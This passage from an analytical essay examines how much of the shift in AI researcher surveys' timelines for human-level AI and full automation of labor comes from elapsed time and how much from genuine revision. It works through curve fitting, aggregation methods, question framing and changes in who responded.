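These causes are easier to separate when forecasters write down what they expect to see along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out what progress up to 2027 would need to look like for Anthropic's forecast to be likely, and expresses regret that Anthropic did not make intermediate predictions of its own. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a simple model that predicts when AI will be able to automate coding from one intermediate measure, how much AI speeds up programmers today. Kokotajlo puts that speed-up at a factor of two, and the model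 assumes that the extra speed grows exponentially. If the speed-up stalled during a year in which the forecaster had given full automation no chance of arriving, the predicted date would still move later, and the whole delay would be revision.

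## How is the calculation done for a group?

The calculations so far started from one forecaster's complete arrival-time distribution. A survey of AI researchers collects only three numbers from each of hundreds of people. To carry the group's forecast forward, an analyst must first fit a distribution to each person's three numbers and then combine the distributions. Some choices in these steps barely move the median date but change the elapsed-time effect severalfold.

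### From three answers to a curve

In each survey, AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and the other half for the probability that it will happen by a given year. It calls these the "fixed-probabilities framing" and the "fixed-years framing". Most fixed-years questions cover 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but those about HLMI use 40 years instead of 50. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the surveys would be consistent.

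These raw answers are not enough to compare surveys. Adamczewski points out that the fixed-years questions refer to different calendar years in each survey. "Within ten years" meant by 2026 in the first survey and by 2033 in the third. Carrying a forecast forward also requires the probability of arrival in the years that have since passed, which respondents were not asked for. Solving both problems requires a curve that gives a probability for every date.

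The gamma curves that AI Impacts fits have two parameters, shape and scale. The scale stretches the curve over more or fewer years. The shape controls the hazard rate, which rises towards a ceiling if the shape is above 1, stays constant if it is 1, and falls towards a floor if it is below 1. The fitted shape therefore determines whether a respondent's time remaining will shrink or grow while she waits, although she was never asked about this.

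For each respondent, the software finds the gamma curve with the smallest total squared gap between its probabilities and hers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of her answers but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but her fitted curve gave 99.98%.

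Adamczewski then tried a different measure of fit and more flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points. Neither changed the aggregate forecast much. That is reassuring about the median date, but less so about the elapsed-time effect. A difference of one percentage point is barely visible on a graph from 0 to 100%, but it could be half of the probability that the group had placed on the first two years.

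### The first years of the curve

For surveys a year or two apart, the probability assigned to the elapsed years comes from the very beginning of the curve, where respondents gave the least information.

In 2023, the median answers to the fixed-years questions about HLMI were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Suppose one respondent gave these three answers. No gamma curve passes through all three. The table shows the three curves that each match two of the answers exactly, with the probability each implies for the first two years.

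| Answers matched | What the curve gives for the other answer | Implied probability in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 years | 66% within 40 years, instead of 50% | 0.4% |
| 10 and 40 years | 24% within 20 years, instead of 30% | 1.0% |
| 20 and 40 years | 17% within ten years, instead of 10% | 3.9% |

The implied probability varies by a factor of about nine, even though the respondent's answers are the same in every row. A least-squares fit gives a value between the extremes. The probability calculated for the next two years therefore depends partly on her answer about the next forty years.

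The fixed-probabilities framing gives a little more information. In 2023, its median respondent put the 10% date for HLMI five years away, and about 15% of respondents put it two years away or less. For most people in this half, too, the earliest answer falls after the first year or two. A comparison across six years is more reliable here than one across fourteen months, because many respondents' 10% dates fall within six years.

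### One curve from many

AI Impacts calls the aggregate forecast an "equal mixture" of the individual curves. If one respondent gives a 40% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the aggregate forecast is 25%.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a different method for a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. They also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then defined the group's curve by the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters. These medians may come from different people, so the group's forecast may not match any respondent's. Zhang and colleagues had planned to average probabilities but switched because they had seen evidence that the median method is more accurate. It is also less sensitive to outliers.

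They applied their method to the 2016 answers as well, which makes it possible to compare two aggregate forecasts from the same survey:

| Aggregation of the 2016 HLMI answers | Probability by 2025 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 10% | 2061 |
| Median of fitted parameters | 2% | 2058 |

The median dates are only three years apart, but the probabilities for the years up to 2025 differ by a factor of five. If we carry each curve forward to 2025, the new median date is where the first curve reaches 55% and the second reaches 51%. On the curve from Zhang and colleagues, rising from 50% to 51% takes less than a year, while rising from 50% to 55% takes about three and a half years. The five-point rise would take longer on the averaged curve, which they found to be flatter in the 2019 data.

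The gap arises because a minority of respondents expect AI very soon, and their high probabilities raise the average more than the median. In the 2023 fixed-years answers, the average probability of HLMI within ten years was 18%, while the median was 10%. At least 15% of respondents gave it no chance, and at least 15% gave it 50% or more.

Adamczewski compared the average of the probabilities at each date with their median. For every milestone he plotted, the median curve starts below the average, later overtakes it, and is more concentrated overall. He prefers the median but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". His headline forecast for 2023 uses the median and also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches those levels in 2031 and 2110. Part of that difference comes from adding the FAOL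 answers, not from using the median.

Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. This method is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric version falls to 1.0%. This matters for the early years, where many respondents give tiny probabilities. But a single respondent at exactly 0% makes the geometric version zero, and so many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100% that he could not use it.

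### Averaging first or conditioning first

There is only one way to condition a single forecaster's curve on AI not having arrived, but with a group, an analyst can either condition each person's curve and then average the results, or average the curves and then condition the result. The two procedures can give very different answers.

Suppose two forecasters have constant hazard rates of 20% and 1% a year. Their medians are 3.5 and 69 years away, and the average of their curves has a median 11.2 years away. Six years then pass without AI.

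| | At the start | After six years, conditioning each person | After six years, conditioning the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the 20% forecaster | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Pooled median, counted from now | 11.2 years | 11.2 years | 41.6 years |
| Pooled median, counted from the start | year 11.2 | year 17.2 | year 47.6 |
| Move in the pooled median date | – | 6 years later | about 36 years later |

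If we condition each person's forecast on the event not having happened yet, the expected wait stays the same and the predicted date moves later by the time that has passed. This is because each forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate. The group's average wait is therefore unchanged too.

Conditioning the average also shifts weight to the forecaster who expected a long wait. The 20% forecaster had given AI a 70% chance of arriving in those six years, and the 1% forecaster had given it about 6%, so the years without AI count heavily against the 20% forecaster. The arithmetic is the same as for the single forecaster who was unsure whether AI was easy or hard to build, with people in place of her hypotheses.

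The general rule follows from the conditioning formula. Write Fᵢ(s) for the probability that person i gave to arrival by the later day s, and Cᵢ(t) for her own carried-forward probability of arrival by t. Then:

conditioning each person: average of Cᵢ(t), with equal weights

conditioning the average: average of Cᵢ(t), with weights proportional to 1 − Fᵢ(s)

Conditioning the group's average forecast gives the same result as conditioning each forecast and then averaging if everyone gave the same probability to the elapsed years. Otherwise, conditioning the average usually gives later dates, because it gives less weight to people who put more probability on the elapsed years, and they tend to be the ones who still expect AI soon.

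The invented pair disagree more than most researchers do, but milder disagreement still affects the result. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities answers, respondents' median dates for HLMI ranged from 7 years away at the 15th percentile to 50 years away at the 85th. Two constant-hazard forecasters with those medians have a pooled median 16.2 years away. After six years without HLMI, the pooled median date moves 6 years later if we condition each person's forecast before averaging, and 12 years later if we condition the average.

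Taking a median of the curves can remove the problem. If a third forecaster with a constant hazard rate of 5% joins the original pair, her curve lies between the other two at every date. The median curve is therefore hers, and the passage of six years moves it by six years in either order. The average of the three curves would move by 6 years in one order and about 16 in the other. The median's result depends on the hazard rates keeping the same ranking, and real respondents' rates may not.

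### Which baseline answers which question

Conditioning each person shows what the survey would have reported if everyone had answered again after learning only that AI had not arrived. AI Impacts gives every respondent equal weight in each round, however badly that person's earlier forecast turned out, so a baseline for its surveys should do the same. This person-by-person baseline is the right one for asking whether researchers changed their minds. (If the survey draws new respondents, it also assumes that they resemble the old ones.)

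Conditioning the average is useful to someone who has adopted the published curve as her own forecast, such as a planner who read the survey in 2016 and wants to know what it implies six years later. She has reason to give less weight to the respondents who expected AI by then. This pooled baseline is a reasonable update for her, but it does not describe the results of a repeated survey.

Using the pooled baseline for the wrong purpose can show a large revision where there was none. If the 20% and 1% forecasters both repeat their old views after six years, the new survey's median is year 17.2, while the pooled baseline's is year 47.6. An analyst who compared the two would report a 30-year revision towards earlier AI, although neither forecaster had changed their view. The error also arises over short gaps. After one year, the pooled median for this pair should move by about 4 years and the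 person-by-person median by one.

The person-by-person baseline also has a weakness. If a respondent gave AI a 90% chance of arriving within five years, at most 10% of her original probability is left after six. Her carried-forward forecast then comes entirely from the far end of a fitted curve, a part she said nothing about, yet it counts as much as anyone else's.

The calculation also requires the individual answers. AI Impacts has released an anonymized dataset for 2022, and Adamczewski's open-source code includes the 2023 data, so it can be done for those rounds. With only the published aggregate curve, readers can calculate just the pooled baseline, which will probably overstate how far the date should have moved.

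### How the wording of the question enters

The 2023 median for HLMI was twice as far away under fixed years as under fixed probabilities, and the raw answers differed by the same factor. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within five years under fixed probabilities and within ten years under fixed years. For a 50% chance, the figures were 20 years and 40 years.

The pattern extends to particular jobs, such as retail salespeople in Adamczewski's example. The median respondent gave a 50% probability that machines could do this job by 2043. When other people were asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of their answers, so most named an earlier year.

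Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019. They describe the timelines under fixed probabilities as 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which means about 43% shorter. Neither they nor Grace and colleagues know which framing gives more accurate forecasts.

The framing changes how much probability falls on the elapsed years. With constant hazard rates, the fixed-probabilities median of 17 years implies a 4.6% chance of arrival in the first fourteen months, and the fixed-years median of 34 years implies 2.4%. As years pass without arrival, a baseline that pools the two halves also shifts weight towards people who received the fixed-years questions, as if they had been better forecasters, when they may differ only in which questions they received. For these two medians the shift is small, from 50% to 53% after six years.

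To keep differences in question wording from affecting the comparison, an analyst can carry each half of the survey forward separately and compare it with the same half of the next survey. A change that appears in both halves is unlikely to come from the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the time remaining fell by 12 years in each half.

### Respondents who answer "never"

A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of someone who thinks AI may never arrive. Zhang and colleagues warn that this probably makes their aggregate curve too steep and that readers should treat its distant end with caution. AI Impacts substitutes 100 million years for "never", but this matters less, since Grace and colleagues report that changing the number made no difference to their analysis.

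One reason may be that few people wrote "never". Adamczewski lists a mean answer of about 457,000 years for the 90% date of HLMI in the 2023 survey. With roughly 860 people in that half of the survey, four entries of 100 million years would be enough to produce that mean. The mean for the 50% date is about 1,300 years, so none of the entries for that date can have been that large.

An individual "never" can still distort the early years of a fitted curve. A respondent might give a 10% chance of AI within 50 years and write "never" for both 50% and 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve then has to climb very slowly between year 50 and year 100 million, and the only gamma curves that do so rise steeply at the start. The fitted curve therefore assigns her about a 6.5% chance of AI within two years, which is too high for someone so sceptical.

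People in the fixed-years half can't write "never", but they can give 0% for every period. For FAOL, at least 15% of them gave 0% even for the next fifty years. Any curve that stays near zero for fifty years fits those answers, whether it then reaches 50% after a century or after ten thousand years. The published median for FAOL in 2023 was 93 years away, well past the last year this half of the survey asked about. A FAOL median therefore depends on extrapolation at both ends, since the elapsed years come before the first year asked about and the median comes after the last.

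### Why a range is better than one number

The confidence band that AI Impacts draws around its aggregate forecast shows how much the average might have varied with a different sample of respondents, not how much it depends on these choices. The band is narrow because the samples are large, but respondents disagreed widely. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%.

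An analyst should therefore calculate several baselines and report the range. If the individual answers are available, the analyst should condition each person's forecast using at least two plausible curves for the early years, keep the two framings separate, and try both a median and an average. If only the aggregate is available, the range can run from no change in the dates to the pooled baseline calculated with a generous probability for the elapsed years. The lower end is safe because elapsed time cannot make any individual's dates earlier, so it cannot make the group's dates earlier.

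The range matters less when the published change is large. Suppose the old aggregate forecast gave a 2% to 6% probability that AI would arrive in the years that have since elapsed, and its cumulative probability rose by one percentage point a year around the median. Elapsed time alone should then have moved the median date one to three years later. If the new survey's date is ten years earlier than the old one, the revision is 11 to 13 years, and the uncertainty about the baseline matters little. If the new date is two years later, the revision could be up to a year in either direction, so the survey does not show whether the group came to expect AI sooner or later.

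## How much of the change in AI researcher surveys was elapsed time?

Between 2016 and 2024, the researchers' median date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Elapsed time explains none of this change, since waiting alone can only move a date later. If the 2016 respondents had learned only that HLMI had not arrived, their median should have moved to about 2066 by 2024, so the revision was about 24 years. More than half of that revision came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change before 2022 is harder to interpret because the HLMI date moved slightly earlier while the FAOL date moved much later.

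### The four surveys

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI 10% date | HLMI median | FAOL 10% date | FAOL median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 11–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, who set them side by side. Far fewer people answered each question than took the survey. The HLMI question had 259 answers in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, and the FAOL question had 97, 202 and 774. (The 2016 counts include answers that data cleaning may have removed.)

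AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The two dates in the table come from Portfolio's account, which gives medians but no 10% dates. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and the analysts then removed those they had invited by mistake.

The table uses the recalculated 2022 HLMI median of 2060 instead of the 2059 that AI Impacts first reported. One year is a small difference for a forecast this distant, but it is as large as the whole published change since 2016.

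### A curve through two published dates

AI Impacts reports only raw changes, so the carried-forward dates and revisions in this section are calculated from its published dates. A curve drawn through the 10% date and the median gives an estimate of the probability that respondents placed on the elapsed years.

The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components, is convenient because its hazard rate can rise, fall or stay constant. Let m be the time remaining in years. On a Weibull curve, the hazard rate added up over the first t years is:

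A(t) = 0.693 × (t / m)^k

The probability of arrival within t years is 1 − exp(−A(t)), which is 50% when t equals m. The number k controls the shape, and the 10% date fixes it. A 10% probability corresponds to an added-up hazard of 0.105, so:

k = ln(0.693 / 0.105) / ln(m / years to the 10% date)

In 2016 the median was 45 years away and the 10% date nine years away, which makes k about 1.17. The hazard rate therefore rises slowly. By 2022 the added-up hazard had reached 0.693 × (6/45)^1.17, or 0.066, which means that the 2016 forecast gave HLMI about a 6.3% chance of arriving in those six years. A forecaster who starts counting in 2022 needs a further 0.693 to reach her new median, so the total must reach 0.759:

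45 × (0.759 / 0.693)^(1/1.17) = 48.6 years after 2016

The carried-forward median is therefore 2064.6, and the elapsed-time effect is 3.6 years.

A Weibull curve does not fit the whole forecast well. The published 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, while a Weibull curve through its 10% date and median reaches 80% in about 2076. A log-normal curve through the same two points reaches it in about 2101. But the carried-forward median depends mainly on the elapsed years and on the few years just after the old median. For the 2016 forecast, the log-normal curve gives a carried-forward median of 2065.0, less than half a year from the Weibull result.

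Both curves describe the aggregate forecast, so this is the pooled baseline, which probably overstates how far the median should have moved.

### The HLMI median

The table applies the Weibull calculation to each step, counting in whole calendar years. Changes are in years, and a minus sign means earlier.

| Step | Earlier median | Carried forward | New median | Total change | Elapsed-time effect | Revision |
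|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | 2064.6 | 2060 | −1 | +3.6 | −4.6 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | 2060.6 | 2047 | −13 | +0.6 | −13.6 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2047 | 2047.8 | 2042 | −5 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
| 2016 to 2024 | 2061 | 2066.0 | 2042 | −19 | +5.0 | −24.0 |

The decimals only show the calculation, because the published dates are rounded to whole years. The last two gaps between surveys were each about fourteen months rather than twelve, but using fourteen would move the carried-forward dates by less than a quarter of a year.

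From 2016 to 2022, the published date changed by one year, but the forecast was revised by nearly five. Two extreme cases put limits on that revision without relying on the curve for the early years. If the 2016 respondents had given HLMI no chance of arriving before 2022, the elapsed-time effect would be zero and the revision would be one year. They cannot have given it more than a 10% chance of arriving in those six years, because their forecast did not reach 10% until 2025. If they had given it the full 10%, the carried-forward median would move to between 2067 and 2069, depending on the curve, and the revision would be seven to nine years.

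AI Impacts put the fall in time remaining for this step at about eight years, using the first-reported 2059. Waiting alone would have cut the time remaining from 45 years to 42.6, so about 2.4 of the eight years were elapsed time and about 5.6 were revision.

The choice of curve barely affects the result for 2022 to 2023. The Weibull curve assigns a probability of 1.2% to the first year after the 2022 survey, and the log-normal assigns 0.3%. Even if the true figure were 4%, the median should have shifted later by only two or three years, but it shifted earlier by 13. Measured as time remaining, the change is 14 years, from 38 to 24, and elapsed time accounts for only about 0.4 years of it.

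The 2023 survey followed the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety. These events may have contributed to the revision, but the surveys cannot confirm this because respondents don't explain why they chose their dates. On some other questions, the median answer did not change. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Those questions count years from the arrival of HLMI, so the time that passes between surveys does not directly affect the answers. Researchers apparently came to expect HLMI sooner without changing their view of what would follow it, although a median of round-number answers can stay the same even when many individual answers change.

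The revision between 2023 and 2024 was smaller, at nearly six years, but large for a period of fourteen months. It is also based on a single published date. Without a 10% date for 2024, we can't tell whether the whole forecast moved or mainly its middle.

The 2024 answers were already more than 18 months old when the results appeared, so readers can make the same adjustment to them. If the 2024 forecast had the same shape as the 2023 forecast, carrying it forward from December 2024 to September 2026 moves the median about a year and a half later, from 2042 to 2043 or 2044. Readers who have followed AI over those months will also revise the forecast based on what they have learned.

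### Why the 10% date moved the other way

Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 survey has earlier medians but later 10% dates than the 2016 survey. For HLMI, the median moved from 2061 to 2047 and the 10% date from 2025 to 2027. Researchers seem to have become more confident that HLMI would come by mid-century and less confident that it would come soon.

Carrying the 2016 forecast forward to 2023 removes most of the puzzle. The Weibull curve gives HLMI a 7.5% chance of arriving in those seven years, so by 2023 the old forecast had used up three-quarters of its first 10%. To find the next 10%, a forecaster had to look beyond 2025:

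| HLMI, 2016 to 2023 | 2016 survey | Carried forward to 2023 | 2023 survey | Total change | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2025 | 2030.5 | 2027 | +2 | −3.5 |
| Median | 2061 | 2065.3 | 2047 | −14 | −18.3 |

Both dates were therefore earlier than elapsed time alone implied. The 10% date appears to have moved later only because the seven years between surveys pushed it out further than the revision pulled it back. The same is true of FAOL, whose 10% date moved from 2036 to 2037. The carried-forward date was about 2042, so the revision made it about five years earlier.

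The result for the 10% date is less certain than the one for the median. The log-normal curve puts the carried-forward HLMI date at 2029 instead of 2030.5, which shrinks the revision to about two years. On the pooled baseline, the revision is still towards an earlier date if the 2016 forecast put more than about 3% probability on the first seven years. A lower figure seems implausible, because the forecast would then have to add another seven points in the next two years.

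Conditioning each respondent separately could reverse this result, because a minority expected HLMI very soon. Suppose one respondent in ten was certain in 2016 that it would arrive within ten years. If all of them were still certain in 2023, their answers alone would give the group a 10% chance of HLMI by 2026, and a survey result of 2027 would be a revision to a later date. The published dates therefore don't prove that researchers as a group had become less doubtful about the near future, though a later 10% date isn't evidence that they had become more doubtful.

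Elapsed time accounts for nearly all of the four-year delay in the 10% date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2016 forecast, carried forward to 2022, has a 10% date of 2029.6 on the Weibull curve and 2028.2 on the log-normal, compared with 2029 in the 2022 survey.

### Full automation of labor

The FAOL medians are much further away, and they have swung more widely:

| Step | Earlier median | Carried forward | New median | Total change | Elapsed-time effect | Revision |
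|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2138 | 2143.1 | 2164 | +26 | +5.1 | +20.9 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2164 | 2164.4 | 2116 | −48 | +0.4 | −48.4 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2116 | 2117.0 | 2098 | −18 | +1.0 | −19.0 |

In the first step, the published date moved 26 years later. Elapsed time accounts for about five of those years, and revision for the other 21 or so. Over the same period, the HLMI forecast, which seems to cover the same subject, was revised by nearly five years towards an earlier date.

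The typical respondent's answers suggest that elapsed time explains less of the delay than the group's curve implies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives the median answers to the FAOL question as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Each figure is double the one before, so a log-normal curve passes through all three. That curve gives FAOL about a one in ten million chance of arriving within six years, so waiting six years should leave its median date unchanged. The group's forecast reached 10% after only 20 years because some respondents expected FAOL much sooner. The elapsed-time effect was nil on the typical respondent's answers and about five years on the group's curve, which leaves between 21 and 26 years of delay that elapsed time doesn't explain.

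### The same revisions as probabilities

The difference between a revision of 21 years and one of five is smaller than it looks, because a small change in probability moves a median a long way when that median is more than a century away. Near their medians, the 2016 curve for HLMI rises by a little under one percentage point a year and the curve for FAOL by about a quarter of a point.

The probability that each new survey gives to arrival by the carried-forward median date shows how much forecasts were revised. It would be 50% if nobody had changed their mind. In 2023, for example, the HLMI forecast put the chance at 62% to 67%, depending on the curve, so the revision was 12 to 17 percentage points. The last row assumes that the 2024 forecasts had the same shape as those from 2023.

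| Step | HLMI, revision in years | HLMI, revision in points | FAOL, revision in years | FAOL, revision in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 5 earlier | about +4 | 21 later | −5 to −6 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 14 earlier | +12 to +17 | 48 earlier | +11 to +15 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 6 earlier | +8 to +11 | 19 earlier | +6 to +8 |

Measured this way, the results for the two questions are much more alike. The 14-year and 48-year revisions of 2023 are about the same size. Between 2016 and 2022 the answers still moved in opposite directions, but the shifts are smaller, at four points one way and five or six the other.

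Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Adamczewski found that answers varied widely, so a standard deviation of about 35 points between respondents is a reasonable guess. With samples of 97 and 202 people, a difference of up to about nine points between two surveys would then be unremarkable, even if researchers as a whole had not changed their views. For HLMI, with 259 and 461 answers, the corresponding figure is about five points. Neither revision between 2016 and 2022 exceeds the figure for its question.

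The 2023 revisions are well above their thresholds, which fall to about four points for HLMI and between five and six for FAOL. Grace and colleagues tested the FAOL change directly among respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. Using a method that sets aside the most extreme answers, they found that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. For HLMI, even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates had a median only 34 years away, nearer than the combined forecast of 2022.

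So the five-year revision in the HLMI median between 2016 and 2022 is the best estimate from that question, but it is weak evidence that researchers had changed their minds. Someone who had seen only the FAOL answers would have concluded the opposite, on evidence that was no stronger. From 2022 onwards both questions point the same way. (These sampling calculations assume that each survey drew on similar researchers, which is a separate matter.)

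### Why the two questions disagree

The HLMI and FAOL medians differ in the direction of change, but they differ much more in the date itself. The FAOL median was 77 years later than the HLMI median in 2016, 104 years later in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Expected disruption may explain some of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but it cannot be the main reason. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars and other catastrophes. In the 2023 forecasts, the probability of arrival by 2037 is about one in three for HLMI and 10% for FAOL. For disruption alone to account for that gap, it would have to stop or delay about 70% of the cases in which HLMI would otherwise have arrived by 2037. Few researchers can have thought that a catastrophe on that scale was so likely within fourteen years.

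Grace and colleagues suggest two misreadings that could explain more of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Respondents may think of an occupation as including physical work and of a task as something done at a computer. Or they may take "full automation of labor" to mean that machines have actually replaced the workers, although the question tells them to consider only whether machines could. Under either reading, respondents would expect FAOL to come later than HLMI. Thinking about specific jobs first may also lead them to notice obstacles that they would not think of when asked about tasks.

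If respondents misread the FAOL question in the same way every time, the error would cancel out when we compare FAOL dates across surveys, and the measured revisions would still be sound. But if their reading changed from year to year, the change would show up as revision. For example, a researcher who had used ChatGPT might start to picture an occupation as mostly desk work, and bring her FAOL date forward by decades without changing her view of robots. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates fell from 104 years to 56, as we might expect if the two questions were coming to mean the same thing to respondents. The fall fits equally well with both dates simply moving closer to the present, since the time remaining for FAOL was roughly three to four times that for HLMI in each survey from 2016 to 2024.

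### The 32 repeated tasks

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks. The 2023 survey included 39, such as folding laundry and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a hit artist. The questions on 32 of these tasks were the same as in 2022 and, apart from small updates to the descriptions, the same as in 2016. Each respondent received four tasks, so each task had about 250 forecasts.

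Between 2022 and 2023, the median dates for the repeated tasks moved 1.0 year earlier on average. They moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. That split alone is not decisive, because 32 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly about 11% of the time. The average shift is stronger evidence. Grace and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.18 years. A standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks would ordinarily imply about 0.35, but even with that larger figure, the shift is nearly three standard errors from zero.

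Task dates moved an average of only 1.0 year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI, partly because the tasks were already expected sooner. The 2023 forecasts gave 35 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Elapsed time matters much more for events this close than it does for HLMI. If a task has a constant hazard rate, fourteen months without achieving it should move its median date 1.2 years later. An average shift of 1.0 year earlier would then be a revision of about 2.2 years, more than double the published change. Some of the 11 tasks whose dates moved later may have moved by less than the 1.2 years expected from waiting, in which case respondents had become more optimistic about them.

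However, this calculation assumes that everyone knows the task has not been achieved. That is a safe assumption for HLMI and for tasks such as proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, which had a 2023 median 22 years away, but not for many of the other tasks. The survey kept every task from 2016, whether or not machines could do it by then. One task is translating about as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages, which a respondent in 2022 could reasonably have thought machines already did.

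The survey's definition of "feasible" also makes it harder to tell when a task has become feasible. A task counts if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. A laboratory might have been able to do so for years without trying, so the absence of a demonstration doesn't show that the task isn't yet feasible.

Suppose the 2022 survey put a task's median at 2026, with a constant hazard rate, and the 2023 survey put it at 2025. What the earlier forecast implied for 2023 depends on what people knew by then:

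- If they knew that the task was still not feasible, the carried-forward median was 2027.2, and the revision was 2.2 years.
- If they had no way of telling, they had nothing to condition on. The old forecast stood unchanged at 2026, and the revision was one year.
- If they knew that the task had become feasible, the old forecast had an answer, and there was no arrival date left to revise.

Respondents to the same question were probably spread across all three positions. The conditioning formula divides by 1 − F(s), which is correct only for the first group. For the third group, it conditions on something false.

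The questionnaire's format also distorts the dates. Respondents say how many years away a task is, so they cannot give a date in the past. Someone who thinks machines became good enough at translation in 2020 has to answer "0 years" each time. Analysts would record her date as 2022 in one survey and 2023 in the next, so the task would appear to slip by a year even though her opinion had not changed. This pushes the dates of achieved tasks later, and the average shift of 1.0 year includes any such tasks.

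For most tasks, the median also falls less than ten years ahead, and ten years is the shortest interval in the fixed-years questions, so small differences in the fitted curves can easily shift a date by a year.

The repeated tasks support the view that researchers became somewhat more optimistic about AI between 2022 and 2023, but they can't be used to measure by how much. A future survey could make them usable by asking respondents whether each task is already feasible, and for a forecast only if they say it isn't.

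## Did people change their minds, or did different people answer?

AI Impacts sends each survey to a newly drawn list of authors, so the 14-year revision in the HLMI median between 2022 and 2023 is a difference between two groups of people. It could have appeared even if no researcher had changed her mind.

Suppose a field contains two kinds of researcher. One kind gives AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2050 and the other gives it 30%. If half of a survey's respondents are of each kind, the average is 50%. If 60% of the next survey's respondents are of the first kind, the average rises to 54%, although everyone still thinks what they thought before. The average would also rise to 54% if the mix stayed the same and every respondent added four points. In general:

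change in the average = effect of changed answers + effect of a changed mix of respondents

A repeated cross-section shows only the combined effect of people changing their minds and different people answering. These effects can cancel out, so a steady average doesn't show that people kept their views.

A panel avoids the problem by asking the same people again, but panels on AI timelines are rare. Most of the evidence on whether people changed their minds comes from 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, a larger panel that began in 2025, and a few people who have published more than one forecast.

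### Who answered in 2023

The most visible change in who was surveyed came in 2023, when AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) to NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues separately analyzed the respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. These respondents' views were very similar to those of the whole sample, so the extra venues probably don't explain the earlier dates.

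That check controls for the change in venues but not for who responded. NeurIPS has different authors each year, and they choose whether to answer. If the launch of ChatGPT made researchers who expect AI soon more likely to respond, the average forecast would have moved earlier at the original two venues as well.

The known differences between respondents are too small to produce the 2023 result. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. If their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, a very large change for one year, the HLMI date would have moved by only about two years. An unmeasured difference would have to be much larger to explain the result. The 2023 revision raised probabilities by at least 12 percentage points, so if three in ten respondents differed in some unmeasured way from the people they replaced, they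 would have had to give probabilities 40 points higher.

Changes in who answered are harder to dismiss over longer periods. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it since 2018. The field's forecast moved by about 18 years between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, but many of the people who gave the later forecast were not in the field in 2016.

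### New respondents in 2019

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is unusual because it used both designs. For the cross-section, they wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They received 524 responses, of which 289 included usable forecasts of human-level AI. Most people answered in September and October 2019. A technical error had removed questions from some copies, so the people affected received a corrected survey in March 2020.

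The new respondents' median date was 2060. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they analysed the 2016 answers by the same method, and they describe the result as showing stability. The median moved two years later over a little more than three years, which looks like the effect of elapsed time, but whether it is depends on how the analyst combines the answers.

| Sample and method | 2016 median | 2019 median | Total change | Elapsed-time effect | Revision |
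|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New respondents, median of fitted parameters | 2058 | 2060 | +2 | 0 to +0.7 | +1.3 to +2 |
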